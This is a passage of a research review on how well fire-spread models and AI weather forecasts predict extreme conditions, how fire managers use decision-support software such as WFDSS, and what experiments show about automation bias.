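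The models tended to underpredict how fast fires spread when the wind was light or the fuel was moist, the conditions that planners prefer for prescribed burns. However, the sample left out prescribed fires and any wildfire that lasted less than an hour. Fires that barely moved were probably less likely to be included, which would make almost any model look too slow, so the real bias could be smaller than the measured one.

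Models that predict where fire is likely over a whole year need a different test. *Benchmarking performance of annual burn probability modeling against subsequent wildfire activity* compared maps from FSim, a conventional simulation system, with the fires that followed in California from 2020 to 2023, and found strong predictive ability. It also found that up-to-date maps were key to accuracy, especially on land that had recently changed. This is encouraging for deciding which forests to treat, but an annual map is little help in deciding whether to light a prescribed fire on a particular day.

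### AI weather models and broken records

A burn decision depends heavily on wind and humidity, and AI has changed weather forecasting faster than it has changed fire modelling. By 2026 AI weather models were beating the best physics-based models on most standard measures of average accuracy. Researchers disagreed about whether the AI models were also better at forecasting weather more extreme than any in their training data.

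In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They looked for grid cells where the weather in 2020 had broken the local record for that month, and found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records worldwide.

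Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but on record-breaking days HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The further the weather went past the old record, the more the AI forecasts underestimated how extreme it would be. These AI models are a real-world case of Model A from the earlier example.

Three other groups argued that the comparison was unfair, mainly because a single-number AI forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Developers train these models to minimise squared error, and the average does that. Suppose an afternoon has a 20 per cent chance of 40 mph wind and an 80 per cent chance of 15 mph wind. The average is 20 mph, which matches neither outcome. A burn boss with a limit of 25 mph would see that forecast and go ahead. HRES instead simulates one physically possible afternoon, so it will sometimes forecast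 40 mph.

The critics also object to scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score very well. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the analysis on days when the forecast itself broke the record. HRES still performed best. This weakens the second objection but not the first.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested the same three AI models on the same year and got nearly the opposite result. They converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, using the weather that had followed similar forecasts, and scored those probabilities on all days, with extra weight on extremes. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including wind speed and record-level thresholds.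 The conversion used data from the same year as the test, which forecasters did not have at the time, so the scores show what a forecaster could in principle have extracted.

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with between 9 and 21 per cent for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the corrected version then predicted too many records, and the AI models still scored better overall.

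*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) added cold and wind, and tested four AI ensembles at lead times of two to ten days. AI was ahead on heat and cold records almost throughout. On wind, its advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the lead time grew. The paper also found that changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of older models that forecast a single number. Both datasets combine observations with a physics-based model, so neither is a direct measurement.

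*AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that AI models can predict events with no local precedent by learning from other regions. Zhang and colleagues mention a likely example, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well.

Together, the four comparisons favour AI ensembles over the raw physics ensemble for extreme heat. They also give a good reason not to read a single-number AI forecast as a worst case. They are much less helpful for deciding whether to light a burn, because none of them tested humidity and the AI advantage looks least secure for wind. Biegert and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues also used grid cells about 100 miles from north to south, which are too large to show wind turning up a canyon.

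Record-breaking weather may be the wrong test, because a burn can escape in ordinary wind, as the Las Dispensas burn did. Agencies would learn more from testing AI forecasts against past spot forecasts at burn sites.

### Two research systems

The first part of the crew-allocation system described earlier predicts how much each fire will grow. Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues built it from 8,336 daily records of American fires between 2015 and 2024, combined with weather, terrain and satellite data (*Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, 2026).

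The team's main difficulty was that dispatchers send more crews to worse fires. A model based only on patterns in the data could therefore make crews appear to do little good, or even to make fires grow. To reduce this problem, the team used double machine learning, which predicts both a fire's growth and its number of crews from the surrounding conditions, then compares those predictions with what happened. If a fire had more crews than predicted and also grew less than predicted, that is evidence that the crews helped.

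The second part searches for the best combined plan, allowing for travel and rest. According to the team, this plan can save twice as much area from burning as simple rules based on a fire's size or distance. If 100,000 acres would burn with no crews and a simple rule saves 10,000, the optimised plan would save 20,000, and 80,000 would still burn. This gain is estimated with a model, because nobody can rerun a fire season with the crews in different places.

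Boussioux and colleagues removed every day on which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, about 15 per cent of the data, partly to get rid of reporting errors. They say the result should not be read as a model of extreme fire behaviour. They also cut each fire's record at the first day without growth. This is sensible for a tool that allocates crews among active fires, but if a fire went quiet and later ran, the data would leave out the later run. An official who used the tool on a fire like Calf Canyon would be using it well outside the range of its training data.

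The Montréal institute Mila and Canada's federal forestry department have built an AI model that maps how likely each area is to burn, and how fast and intensely. The model is an emulator, trained to reproduce the output of the conventional simulator BurnP3+. BetaKit reported in *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* (2026) that it runs 800 to 3,400 times faster than BurnP3+, depending on the hardware, and can produce in hours a map that used to take months. Tom Swystun, a researcher at the department, described its output as "imperfect approximations, but with high fidelity".

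An emulator can match BurnP3+ closely and still be wrong about real fires. If BurnP3+ underestimates how much a valley will burn, a perfect emulator will make the same error, even though it runs thousands of times faster. The table therefore separates agreement with BurnP3+ from accuracy about real fires, as reported by each system's developers or testers.

| System | Speed | Agreement with an existing model | Agreement with real fires |
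|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire Analyst (mostly conventional) | Simulates new fires automatically | Not the aim | Mean error of 47% in spread speed |
| FSim maps (conventional) | Updated yearly | Not the aim | Strong over four years in California |
| Mila emulator (AI) | 800 to 3,400 times faster than BurnP3+ | "High fidelity", with no figure | None reported |
| Crew allocation (AI and optimisation) | About ten times faster than rival algorithms on medium-sized problems | Not the aim | Growth model fitted to real fires; benefit modelled |

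Speed has value for safety. If recent maps are more accurate, as the FSim comparison indicates, a tool that redraws the map after every large fire or logging job might be more accurate than a slower simulator using old data. Someone would still have to check this against later fires.

### What GAO expects from AI

In *Wildfire Management*, Howard (2025) told Congress on behalf of GAO that AI can add new observations to a forecast more quickly, flag suspicious data for a person to review and combine several models into one prediction. She said machine learning had mostly been used in fire modelling to improve the inputs, such as vegetation maps, and in one study it made the estimates 38 per cent more accurate. Using it to model fire spread itself was promising but at an early stage.

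This is a sensible order in which to adopt AI. Fuel type was the largest source of bias in the California test, followed by wind, so better fuel maps address the largest known source of error. A person can also check a fuel map by walking the site, while a spread prediction is much harder to check.

Besides the shortage of data on rare events, Howard warned that inaccurate information can lead to deaths and property loss. She said agencies need more tests in real operations and trained people to interpret the results. Among the benefits, she listed AI's ability to create plausible synthetic data where real data are missing. This is somewhat doubtful for rare disasters, because synthetic fires can fill the gaps between known cases, but if no record shows cut debris throwing embers over a line, a generator trained on those records is unlikely to produce it.

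### Checks for the day of the burn

A burn boss can't use this evidence to calculate the chance that today's prediction is badly wrong, but it does suggest some questions that a person can answer before ignition.

A burn boss can check whether a conventional model has been tested on a similar case by comparing the site's fuel, slope, wind and moisture with those of the fires in its published tests. Conditions outside the tested range are a reason to add safety margin, but not always to cancel the burn, because some well-built models have stayed accurate beyond that range. Missing urban fuels are a more serious gap. *Three fuel models for predicting urban fire spread* (Moran et al., 2025) offers its models as a stopgap because predictions near towns are unreliable without such fuels. A burn boss working upwind of houses should know whether the software treats built-up areas as burnable.

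AI tools make this check harder because users can't see the training data, which may cover the whole world. Developers could help by publishing simple limits, such as the 4,000-acre cut-off in the crew-allocation work. Any dispatcher can see when a fire has passed that size.

The inputs are easier to check. The burn boss can look up the date of the fuel map and ask what has happened on the ground since then. The burn boss can also check when the forecast was issued and compare its wind and humidity for the past hour with readings at the site, preferably from two instruments. Cardil and colleagues note that data from nearby weather stations can easily correct some wind errors. A model with a mean error of 20 per cent in a careful experiment may do far worse when its fuel map and wind data are out of date.

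The burn boss can also ask for a prediction from a second model. Suppose the two predictions differ sharply on 60 per cent of the days when the first is badly wrong, and on 10 per cent of other days. If the first is badly wrong on 2 days in 100, a sharp difference raises the chance that it is badly wrong that day from 2 per cent to about 11. That would justify calling the forecaster and checking carefully whether the crew could hold the worse of the two predicted fires, but would not alone justify cancelling every time.

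Those figures are invented, and they depend on the two models being reasonably independent. At the State Mine Fire, different simulators used the same forecast and produced the same error. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models they tested also tended to miss the same record-breaking events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. Agreement between two AI forecasts is therefore less reassuring than agreement between an AI forecast and a physics-based one, though even those two often start from the same estimate of the current weather. A wind reading from the ridge is a more independent check than a second forecast of either kind.

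## How fire managers use decision-support systems

Accurate advice only improves a decision if it arrives while the manager is still willing to change that decision. Researchers have studied this mainly by interviewing people who use the software. They mostly describe deciding first and turning to the software afterwards. Most of the interviews are about wildfires rather than prescribed burns, and about conventional models rather than AI.

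### Deciding first, documenting later

The best-studied tool is WFDSS, the federal decision-support system for wildfires. Federal policy requires managers to complete a WFDSS decision when a fire continues after the first response, or when they want to protect property and also let the fire burn for some ecological benefit.

Staff begin by drawing a planning area on a map. The software then fills in the official land-management objectives for that area and the things known to be at risk there, such as houses or rare habitat. Staff add the fire's perimeter, the weather and, if they have time, model projections of its spread. WFDSS recommends a team size based on how staff rate the fire's relative risk, the difficulty of the job and local politics. The finished document includes maps, a course of action, an estimated cost and the administrator's reasons. People write the course of action themselves,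 so the recommended team size is the main advice they can accept or reject.

The software doesn't add anything outside the planning area to its list, so a boundary drawn too tightly, as in the Dragon Bravo fire, can leave out important buildings.

For *Exploring Adoption Success of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System*, Noble (2019) interviewed 42 Forest Service employees, mainly users of the system (WFDSS) in the Pacific Northwest. He picked names at random within each type of user account, so the group ranged from dispatchers to fire behaviour specialists. He and his supervisor, Travis Paveglio, published the work in 2020 as a journal article, *Wildland Fire Decision Support System*.

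Interviewees usually worked out what they wanted to do by talking to other managers before they opened WFDSS, and using it rarely changed their minds much. One said they used the software "to just basically document the decision we've already come to".

The main reason was lack of time. Completing the form could take a whole afternoon while the fire burned, and evacuations came first. The software was also hard to use, and people who opened it a few times a year forgot how it worked. The fire staff who knew it best were busy with the fire, and the biologists and planners who could have run it had other work.

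Crews' actions sometimes differed from the WFDSS decision. The team taking over a fire might never receive the document, or might disregard it and make its own plan. Sometimes the wind had shifted since the document was written. An investigator who reads only the WFDSS record may therefore misjudge both how managers reached a decision and whether anyone carried it out.

Even so, Noble's interviewees found the process useful. It reminded them of things they had missed, such as a building or a protected area, and one said that this could "certainly alter your strategy". Such reminders can help even when the fire model is wrong. On fires that crossed several jurisdictions, people from different agencies put WFDSS on a screen and worked through it together.

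Written reviews, as well as interviews, suggest that the analysis had little influence. Noble cites a 2014 review in which the programme that runs WFDSS found that most objectives in the system's published decisions were so general that "they could apply to any fire in the country". An Interior Department report on the 2016 Chimney Tops 2 fire in Tennessee found that decision-support tools seemed to have played a limited role.

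In *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression*, Fillmore and Paveglio (2023) repeated the exercise in the Southwest with 46 Forest Service employees. They too chose people at random within account types, and interviewed them by phone or video between February and July 2020. The interviewees described small groups that usually met within a day of a fire starting. One administrator thought that taking more than two hours to publish a decision meant "we're not doing something right", since they could always adjust it later.

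These groups depended on a few skilled operators, whom interviewees called "drivers" and often mentioned by name. One forest had perhaps two very good drivers. If both are out on a fire, the administrator may have nobody who can run the analysis or explain its weaknesses.

Interviewees in the Southwest found WFDSS more useful on fires they were allowing to burn for ecological benefit. On those fires, they had time to plan control lines, ask ranchers about fences and talk to nearby towns about smoke. When they meant to put a fire out, the strategy was simple and they saw less need for analysis. Interior's 2026 presumption of full suppression will therefore probably reduce use of the analysis on the fires where managers valued it most.

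### Adjusting the inputs until the software agrees

Experienced managers told Fillmore and Paveglio that they were comfortable "gaming" WFDSS to match their own judgement. People were especially likely to depart from its risk ratings and recommended team sizes when a fire was borderline between two levels. They considered their own experience more nuanced than the software's output.

Managers who change the system's inputs may often be right to do so. Its local data can be years out of date, and one interviewee complained of "some of the weirdest layers" in it. Correcting a bad input is good practice, but changing an input because of the answer it gives is a problem.

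Suppose a manager's first plan is sound nine times in ten, and an independent analysis supports 90 per cent of sound plans but only 30 per cent of unsound ones. If the analysis supports the plan, the chance that the plan is unsound falls from 10 per cent to under 4 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 44 per cent, which is a good reason to look again. A manager who always adjusts the inputs until the analysis agrees learns nothing from the agreement. The chance that the plan is unsound is still 10 per cent, though the manager probably feels surer of the plan.

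Gaming the software also distorts the records. Suppose managers disagree with the first recommendation on 20 fires out of 100, and on 15 of those they change the inputs until the software recommends what they wanted. The final records will show agreement on 95 fires, although managers agreed with the first recommendation on only 80. A researcher who used those records would overestimate how often managers follow the software.

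Some interviewees felt pressure to follow WFDSS because they worried they would be blamed if they overrode it and the fire went badly. One administrator had seen colleagues "really stressed out" about defending a choice that differed from the recommendation, but didn't share their worry. This pressure is the clearest sign of deference in either set of WFDSS interviews, and it comes from fear of blame rather than trust in the software. A manager who fears blame can follow the recommendation or quietly change the inputs, and the final record may look the same either way.

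### Visiting analysts and online maps

One solution for managers who lack the time and skill to run the analysis is to send them people who have both. In 2017 the Forest Service began sending teams of analysts and experienced administrators to large wildfires, under a programme called Risk Management Assistance. The teams brought maps of where firefighting would be hardest, estimates of evacuation times and exercises for comparing strategies. They visited 11 fires that year. By 2020 the programme was helping on 66 fires, all remotely.

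For *A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts*, Schultz, Miller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 administrators who had hosted Risk Management Assistance teams. The interviews covered about half of the 27 fires the teams visited in the first two years. Most administrators valued the discussions, and many said the analysis helped them explain their reasoning to partners, but they generally said it had not changed their decisions.

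Timing was again part of the problem, because some teams arrived after the administrator had published a decision in WFDSS, when it was hard to change course. A few administrators felt second-guessed. One rejected the evacuation data because it did not reflect conditions on the ground. If that account is accurate, the administrator was right, and a study that counted every rejection as a failure to use good advice would have misclassified this one.

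Many administrators said the visits made them more confident, and one called a team "an insurance policy that you're making good decisions". Rapp, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire decision support tools*, warn against using self-reported confidence to judge whether a tool works, because it may be unrelated to the quality of the decision. Schultz and colleagues note that their interviewees had trouble remembering fires from more than a year earlier.

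The programme later moved to an online dashboard that anyone can open. *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management* (Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues, 2025) reports on 94 survey responses about 69 western wildfires in 2021, and on later interviews with 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022. Most survey respondents found the tools accurate, relevant and easy to interpret. Just over half had used them to frame a WFDSS decision, which suggests that the analysis sometimes came before the decision.

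This is the most favourable of the American studies, but it has the least representative sample. Using the dashboard was voluntary, and the researchers think early adopters were probably overrepresented. They could not calculate a response rate, and they wrote the survey with the programme's leaders. Users judged the tools accurate, but nobody compared the maps with what the fires did.

The dashboard's control-line map, which the Las Dispensas reviewers suggested, uses machine learning. Beeton and colleagues report opinions of the tools as a group, so their survey can't show whether people treat this map differently from the conventional ones.

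Two of the comments describe opposite errors. One administrator complained that when the maps showed the need for a big box around a fire, people ignored them and drew a line from local knowledge, which then either burned over or went unused. An incident team member recalled crews succeeding where the maps predicted failure, mostly because the weather or season had changed. Both accounts are plausible because the control-line and difficulty maps assume fixed conditions. No one has counted how often each error happens.

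Respondents trusted the tools more after seeing the final edge of a fire match the maps. Such a match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because crews sometimes use the maps to decide where to build their lines. If the fire stops at one of those lines, the map was useful, but the outcome doesn't show whether the fire would also have stopped at a line the map marked as unsuitable.

Planning control lines before the season removes much of the time pressure. Rapp and colleagues quote a 2021 evaluation in which crews scouted and improved some of these lines during fires, and some of the lines held. But staff did not consistently pass maps of the lines to incoming teams or to firefighters on the ground. An updated version of WFDSS can include these maps, which may help.

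The Forest Service has since built a more formal process, the Incident Strategic Alignment Process, around the same tools. *Wildfire risk-based decision-making*, a study of the process, describes it as combining spatial analysis, expert coaching and structured discussion. The process brings people together to argue about strategy, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of WFDSS. However, some participants complained that decisions seemed to change after the meetings and that nobody had properly recorded why, and they lost trust in the process as a result.

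### Planning a burn

Almost all of this evidence concerns wildfires. For prescribed burns, the closest equivalent is the Interagency Fuel Treatment Decision Support System (IFTDSS), which lets planners edit fuel maps, model fire behaviour and compare treatments in one place. The US Forest Service's *User feedback on the Interagency Fuel Treatment Decision Support System (IFTDSS)* summarises interviews that the University of Idaho conducted with 47 users from various agencies for a survey commissioned in 2023.

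Fire managers said planning prescribed burns was one of their main uses for the system. They liked its simple workflow and its maps, which helped them explain plans to colleagues and the public. They asked for better weather and contingency planning. Both requests matter for safety, since weak contingency plans contributed to several of the escapes described earlier.

The feedback contains very little about how much users relied on the software. The summary doesn't include how often they checked a result against conditions on the ground, or whether they had ever caught a serious error. The Idaho team also manages support for the software, according to Wildfire Magazine (2025), so its assessment was not fully independent.

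The WFDSS findings may not apply to prescribed burns, however. Wildfire managers neglected the analysis largely because it was slow, difficult and late, but burn planners have months, and IFTDSS users describe their software as easy to use. The more likely danger is therefore that a convincing map goes into the plan and nobody examines it critically again, much as happened with the crew calculation at Las Dispensas.

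### Two lessons from Australia

Advice can also fail to arrive. In February 2009, bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria killed 173 people. The royal commission that investigated found that fire predictions had not reached the people who needed them. Neither better modelling nor more scepticism among the people in charge would have solved that problem.

Australian fire agencies also rely on specialists to run fire simulators, including PHOENIX, which models how flames spread and how embers travel. Timothy Neale and Daniel May have studied how these specialists, called fire behaviour analysts, use their judgement to adjust simulator output. An analyst who knows that a simulator overestimates how fast fire spreads in a certain kind of forest can correct the output before an incident controller sees the map. Rapp and colleagues also cite earlier research by Neale among the studies in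 which users insisted that such tools do not make the decisions.

That adjustment resembles gaming WFDSS, but it can be much more useful because the analyst is trying to predict the fire, whereas a manager who games a risk rating is trying to get a plan approved. But an analyst may also shift a map towards what a commander expects. Keeping both the raw and the adjusted versions would help.

Expert adjustment also limits what a commander can learn from accuracy tests. Researchers who tested Australian simulators on ten past fires did not let anyone tune the results. This was a fair test of the software, but an incident controller receives output that an expert has adjusted. The adjusted output could be more or less accurate, and an agency can only find out by scoring both versions against the actual fire.

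### Neglect or blind deference?

Taken at face value, the American interviews support the view that neglect, late use and dependence on a few specialists are more common than blind deference. If managers were obeying the software, they would presumably say it changed their plans, but in both regions and in the study of visiting teams, most said it did not. Rapp, Rabung and colleagues interviewed 27 wildfire and weather professionals across the United States for a 2020 study, and also found that managers often used fire models to confirm their intuition rather than to compare alternatives.

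A manager who ignored a model's advice did well if the advice was wrong, though perhaps by luck. None of these studies checked whether the ignored advice was good, so the evidence shows that managers often don't use advice but not whether they were right to ignore it.

Relying on specialists can also hide how much administrators defer to models. Administrators trusted the fire models in WFDSS more when they knew and trusted the person who ran them. This is sensible if the analyst has a good record and points out weak inputs. But an administrator who would never defer to a computer may accept its output from a respected colleague, and would probably describe that in an interview as taking an expert's advice.

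Interviews are also a poor way to detect automation bias, because people rarely notice it in themselves. A manager who trusts an incomplete map has nothing to report if no harm follows. The clearest examples would be omissions that nobody checked for, such as a cabin missing from a preloaded map layer, and interviewers can't ask about an omission that neither they nor the manager know about.

Managers may also misremember how much a projection influenced them. Someone who sees an early projection and then settles on a plan may sincerely remember having had the plan all along, so "It only confirmed what I thought" may be true of some managers and mistaken for others. Fire culture could also lead managers to understate the influence of decision-support tools, since Rapp and colleagues found that some believe a good manager does not need them. Experiments can avoid these problems because the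 researcher knows when the advice was wrong and can observe what people do.

A manager who ignores most advice can still trust too much in the one forecast that supports the plan, as the Las Dispensas crew did with the wind forecast.

Managers' neglect of decision-support systems may not continue as AI tools spread, because much of it came from practical obstacles that AI could remove. If a system could produce a clear recommendation in seconds, without a trained operator, managers would see it before they had made up their minds. They might then use good advice more often, but they would have less time to form their own view first. We can't tell from the interviews which effect would be larger, because almost none of the interviewees had worked with such a system.

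### The missing record

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what the advice was, what the manager decided and how the fire behaved, all for the same case. None of the user studies described here links the three. Rapp and colleagues reviewed 27 papers, mostly from the United States, on how fire practitioners use these tools and found that comparatively little research had asked whether the tools improve decisions. They included only studies with interviews, focus groups or open-ended survey answers, so their review would have excluded a purely statistical study of agency records.

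They would rather judge a tool by the decision process than by the outcome, asking whether it helped managers state their goals, compare alternatives and choose consistently with their stated values. This makes sense for wildfires, where a careless decision can turn out well and a careful one badly. But a group can follow every step using a projection that is wrong by half and still meet this standard, so someone also has to check the advice against what the fire does.

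The Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) already archives every decision, and agencies map how fires grow, so much of the data needed to study how advice affects decisions exists. The main gap is a record of what the software first advised and what the manager would have chosen without it. Agencies would need to save the software's first output before anyone edits it, and ask the manager to note a provisional choice before seeing that output. This would take a minute or two on a quiet fire but might be unrealistic during an evacuation. Even a sample from the slower fires would show how often advice changes a manager's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

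## Experiments on monitoring automation that rarely fails

Experimenters study automation bias by planting errors in the automation and counting who catches them. Psychologists have run these experiments since the early 1990s, at first with conventional automation in simulated cockpits and process plants, and more recently with AI, mostly in medicine. The participants have been students, pilots and doctors, not fire managers.

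The experiments distinguish two errors that people make when they trust automation too much. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, for example by overlooking visible smoke because no camera raised an alarm. In a commission error, someone follows wrong automated advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, for example by accepting a low risk rating for a fire that has already crossed its control line.

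### Steady automation and the single failure

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to supervise an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were detecting substantially fewer of its failures. The researchers attributed this to complacency, meaning that people stop checking automation properly because they assume it is working.

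When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. But when they were busy, they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

A burn boss is busy in this way on the day of a burn, with a radio, a crew and a moving fire to watch. A technical reviewer reading a plan in an office has fewer distractions, but the reviewer at Las Dispensas still didn't notice that the crew calculations cited in the plan were missing. Overload therefore can't explain every failure of oversight.

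People have some reason to stay alert when automation fails several times an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with only one failure to catch, and found that those doing several tasks at once were more likely to miss it if it came late in a session. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested detection of a single failure over three sessions, with participants flying by hand while they monitored several simulated aircraft displays. People monitored worse when the automation was more reliable and when they had more experience of it. This is worrying for a burn boss who has used the same software for ten seasons without trouble, although the experiment covered only three laboratory sessions.

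A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Better on average, worse when the aid fails

Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not, to test whether omission errors just show that people are bad at watching gauges. She described the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA, and also published it with Mosier and Burdick in 1999.

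The 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a simple flight simulator. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 of these events. For half the students, an aid announced the events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

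Of the six unflagged events, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one aided student followed none.

Yet the aided students still did better overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last.

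| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six. The aid is clearly worth having if every mistake does the same harm, but the students would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of the 12 bad events does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

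The aid looks much better if its failures are rarer. Suppose it had failed on one event in 1,160, which is how often Forest Service burns escape, and the students had responded to each kind of event as they did in the experiment. The aid would then be a net loss only if a mistake on an event where it failed did more than about 285 times as much harm as a mistake on any other event. The students would probably have checked such a reliable aid less often, but even if they had made a mistake every time it failed, the threshold would still be about 150 times.

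Automation that makes people miss its worst failures can still be worth using if those failures are rare enough and not too harmful. The second condition is hard to meet in fire management. An ordinary mistake might waste an afternoon, while a serious escaped fire can destroy hundreds of homes, so the ratio of harm between them could easily be well above 285.

The aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed about two in three of its wrong instructions. The Las Dispensas crew showed a similar gap between what they said about forecasts and what they did. How much people say they trust a tool is apparently a poor guide to how they will use it.

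### Why people miss rare things

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without automation, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

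Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let participants correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Later work found that people still missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct themselves, and the effect has also turned up among experts doing their real jobs. Fire managers have plenty of time to change an answer, but that may not be enough to prevent such misses.

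The best evidence comes from a hospital breast-screening service. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Because the images were the same, the difference probably came mostly from how often the readers expected to find cancer.

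AI screening can make errors rarer in the plans that people review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 burn plans contain a serious error, and an AI checker catches 90 of them and sends those plans back. About one in 1,000 of the remaining plans then contains a serious error, instead of one in 100, and the technical reviewer who reads them will probably become less careful. But even if the reviewer misses all ten errors, fewer get through than if a reviewer without the AI missed 30 of the original 100.

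This calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious. If the ten that the AI misses are the unusual cases that lead to disasters, more houses could be destroyed even though the agency makes fewer errors.

### A second person, a warning and some practice

In a second experiment, which bears directly on crews, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a pilot operated the controls and a co-pilot helped monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems. On average they missed 1.85 of six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

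That is surprising, because if two people each missed 31 per cent of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. Skitka discusses research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic. A second person who is doing something else, or who assumes that the first is watching, helps little.

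She also tried three ways of briefing people. She told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and another that they must. She warned a third about omission and commission errors and explained how to avoid them. People in the warned group followed 2.59 of the aid's wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 in the first group. Telling people they must check had no clear effect, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen, and nothing she tried reduced omission errors.

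People who experience one kind of automation failure seem to become more careful about that kind but not others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, alarms failed to sound for some participants, while the others were only told that this might happen. Those who had experienced the missed alarms checked the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as before and made just as many commission errors.

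People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A burn boss whose forecaster once missed a wind shift may watch the wind closely for years and still accept a crew number without checking it. Trainers therefore need to include each kind of failure they want people to catch. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it would be worth repeating before an agency designs a course around the finding.

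The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. If "prevent" means eliminate, this is compatible with Skitka's finding that a warning in a short briefing reduced commission errors by about a third. A reduction of that size still makes the briefing worthwhile.

### Pathologists with an AI adviser

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with a real AI model's estimates on screen. About half of the AI's estimates were very accurate, and the rest had substantial errors.

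The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But laboratories use a threshold of 25 per cent to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of it. Participants switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 estimates. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

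A tool can therefore reduce average error while doing more harm than good to people who cross a threshold because of its advice. Burn prescriptions contain many thresholds. Across all the estimates, participants weighted their own first answer at 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44. Suppose a burn boss expects humidity to fall to 10 per cent, the software predicts 16 and the plan's minimum is 12. If the burn boss moves 44 per cent of the way towards the software's prediction, the revised estimate is 12.6 per cent, which puts the burn within prescription.

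Rosbach and colleagues treat this pull towards the AI as anchoring, in which a number influences someone's judgement too strongly. They also cite research suggesting that people should generally give well-meant, independent advice about half the weight, so a weight of 0.44 is not obviously a mistake. The results in their appendix are a stronger sign of a problem, because participants still moved towards the AI's advice when it was poor, though by less.

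The rate of automation bias was 7 per cent (38 of 560 cases), within the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found across other medical specialties. The rate when the AI is wrong is probably higher, because the 560 cases include all those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. But the 7 per cent could also be too high, because no group repeated the task without AI. Someone who first estimates 24 per cent might well say 26 two weeks later without any help.

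The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider evidence, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 people labelling data, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about effort matters for fire planning, where rejecting a model's output takes more work than accepting it.

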